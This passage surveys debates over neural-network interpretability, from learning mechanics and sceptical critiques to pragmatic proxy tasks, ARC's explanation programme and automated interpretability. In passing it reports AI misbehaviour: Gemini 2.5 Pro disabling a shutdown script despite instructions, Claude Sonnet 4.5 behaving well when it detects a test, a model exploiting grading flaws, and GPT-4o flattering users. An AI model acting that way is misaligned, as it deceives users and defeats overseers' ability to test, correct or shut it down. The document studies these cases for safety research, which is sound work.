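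Theories of this kind describe averages and totals, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against the comparison with a gas because gas atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. A few averages therefore could not reproduce what a brain does. Learning mechanics doesn't attempt that for networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* likens learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and accepts that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. An engineer might use it to choose the learning rate for the next model, but not to explain why that model refused a particular request.

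We could learn more about individual networks from a theory of training if most networks trained on similar data turned out alike. Image generators with quite different architectures have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random input, which is a sign that this sometimes happens. The evidence is less clear for internal representations, because how similar two networks look depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

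### The record so far

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. In 2020 researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers and found that the highlights barely changed. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When the team slightly changed the format of the task, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

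Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside networks, but they recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. For example, researchers can look for the pattern that goes with honesty and strengthen it without knowing which circuits produce it.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers several kinds of sceptic, including those who think complex systems can't have useful explanations. Potts argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers' full access to a network supports this argument, but people designed only the training, not the mechanisms it produced.

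Potts has better evidence against the claim that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better versions of a rival to the transformer. Potts concedes, however, that interpretability still had no success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts would put most of the near-term effort into hostile testing of a model's behaviour if asked to vouch for its safety, and would treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

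Looking inside a model had a partial success soon afterwards, when Anthropic's researchers used it to repair a broken test. Their tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour had unexpectedly given a rate of 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested and then chose the most ethical action. The researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to know how the model recognises tests, so the case also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that broad patterns can be enough.

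### Practical results or full explanations

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind uses the Sonnet case to argue for a change of aims. Nanda was the first author of the 2023 account of modular addition, and the team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers.

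The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. During much of 2024 it tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but could not say how small the error needed to be. It learned more from practical tests, such as testing its prediction that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, which mostly turned out to be false. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

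The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority, although the behavior could look like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not go on to examine its activations.

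A parable from the wider debate makes a similar point. It is based on a real incident in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, works very hard to find the neurons responsible and supports her hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. Another researcher edits the network based on her hypothesis, and it now labels many gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees very few photographs of black people, and suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly solves the problem.

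Bob understood something about the cause of the error, which was a gap in the data. His success shows that explaining the network isn't always the best way to repair it. But the parable depends on the error being visible in the outputs and the gap being obvious. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test gives Bob no error to start from, as the 0 per cent result for Sonnet 4.5 illustrates.

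Gao compares the difference to two ways of finding a fault in a program. One is to have the program print a few values, guess at the cause, and try again. The other is to use a debugger, which shows the program's full state at each step and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. No debugger of this kind exists for a large network. By Gao's account, every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

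Another objection is that proxy tasks can distort research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 blog post by yogesh, distinguishes teaching people something about a model from improving a chosen score. It argues that when funding and attention follow the score, researchers keep whatever raises it and stop asking whether they have explained anything. Tools that use a network's activations also take more effort than tools that don't, so work that leads to understanding may lose out before it produces results. In a discussion of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, a commenter complained that under such a standard Darwin would have received no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

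*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* anticipates part of this objection. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies more carefully. It also allows tasks that measure understanding, such as an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and their colleagues had to discover it. The objection therefore applies most strongly to tasks in which a score can rise for many reasons, and less to those that require a new prediction about the model's mechanisms. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should continue to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

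The two camps also differ in how much of a network they hope to explain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports intensive research on mechanisms, but in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he set the company a goal in 2025 of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He compares this to an MRI scan. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a scan can show which areas of a brain are active without tracing thoughts from neuron to neuron, so even this ambitious goal may not require a full explanation.

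### Who has to understand

ARC wants a fuller explanation than a scan provides, but not necessarily one that people can read. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano describes two bets behind the plan. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have almost always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. If so, an automatic search like the one that trains networks could also find explanations for them. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

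Even if both bets succeed, Lillicrap and Kording's argument could still hold for people. They raised the possibility that future machines might understand networks that humans cannot.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes to train such machines deliberately. It would give an AI assistant tasks that are hard to do well without learning about a network's internal structure, such as predicting what happens when someone changes a component. In one version, an encoder reduces the network's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the network's behaviour using only that list. People can inspect the list and test many of the answers. According to the paper, with enough data and computing power, the assistant should come to understand the network completely.

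That expectation is optimistic, because natural language autoencoders also pass everything through text that people can read, and many of their sentences are still false. A list of concepts could also be false unless training rewards lists that help a person make correct predictions, which the proposal suggests as a next step. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) has a similar goal of letting people question and edit models in ordinary language, but warns that a model's own written reasoning does not reliably show what happens inside it.

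AI systems did a good deal of interpretability work in 2026. Their work included labelling features, turning the *Breakout* network back into code, and finding out why one of Anthropic's models exploited flaws in its grading. ARC's researchers use AI extensively, and Christiano was hiring someone to automate more of their work.

People already knew the answer in the *Breakout* and grading cases, so the results are easy to check, but they don't show how well the same systems would explain a network that nobody understands. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes about trained game-playing networks are a reason for caution. Christiano warns that AI systems may continue to produce conceptual research that looks good in the short term, and that people may not be able to judge unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to rely on them.

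*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* considers the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. It replies that people will have to oversee AI systems unless they are willing to let those systems police themselves, and that a theory people can read gives them a way to provide that oversight. This is a good reason for people to understand something, but they may not need to follow the whole explanation, because they could check its predictions instead. Sampling can confirm predictions about common mistakes, but not about failures too rare to turn up in a sample.

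With a compact proof, a person would need to understand only the argument that the checking program is sound, without having to trust whoever wrote the explanation. But ARC considers such proofs unworkable for large networks, so overseers would have to rely on estimates and decide when they had searched enough for hidden connections.
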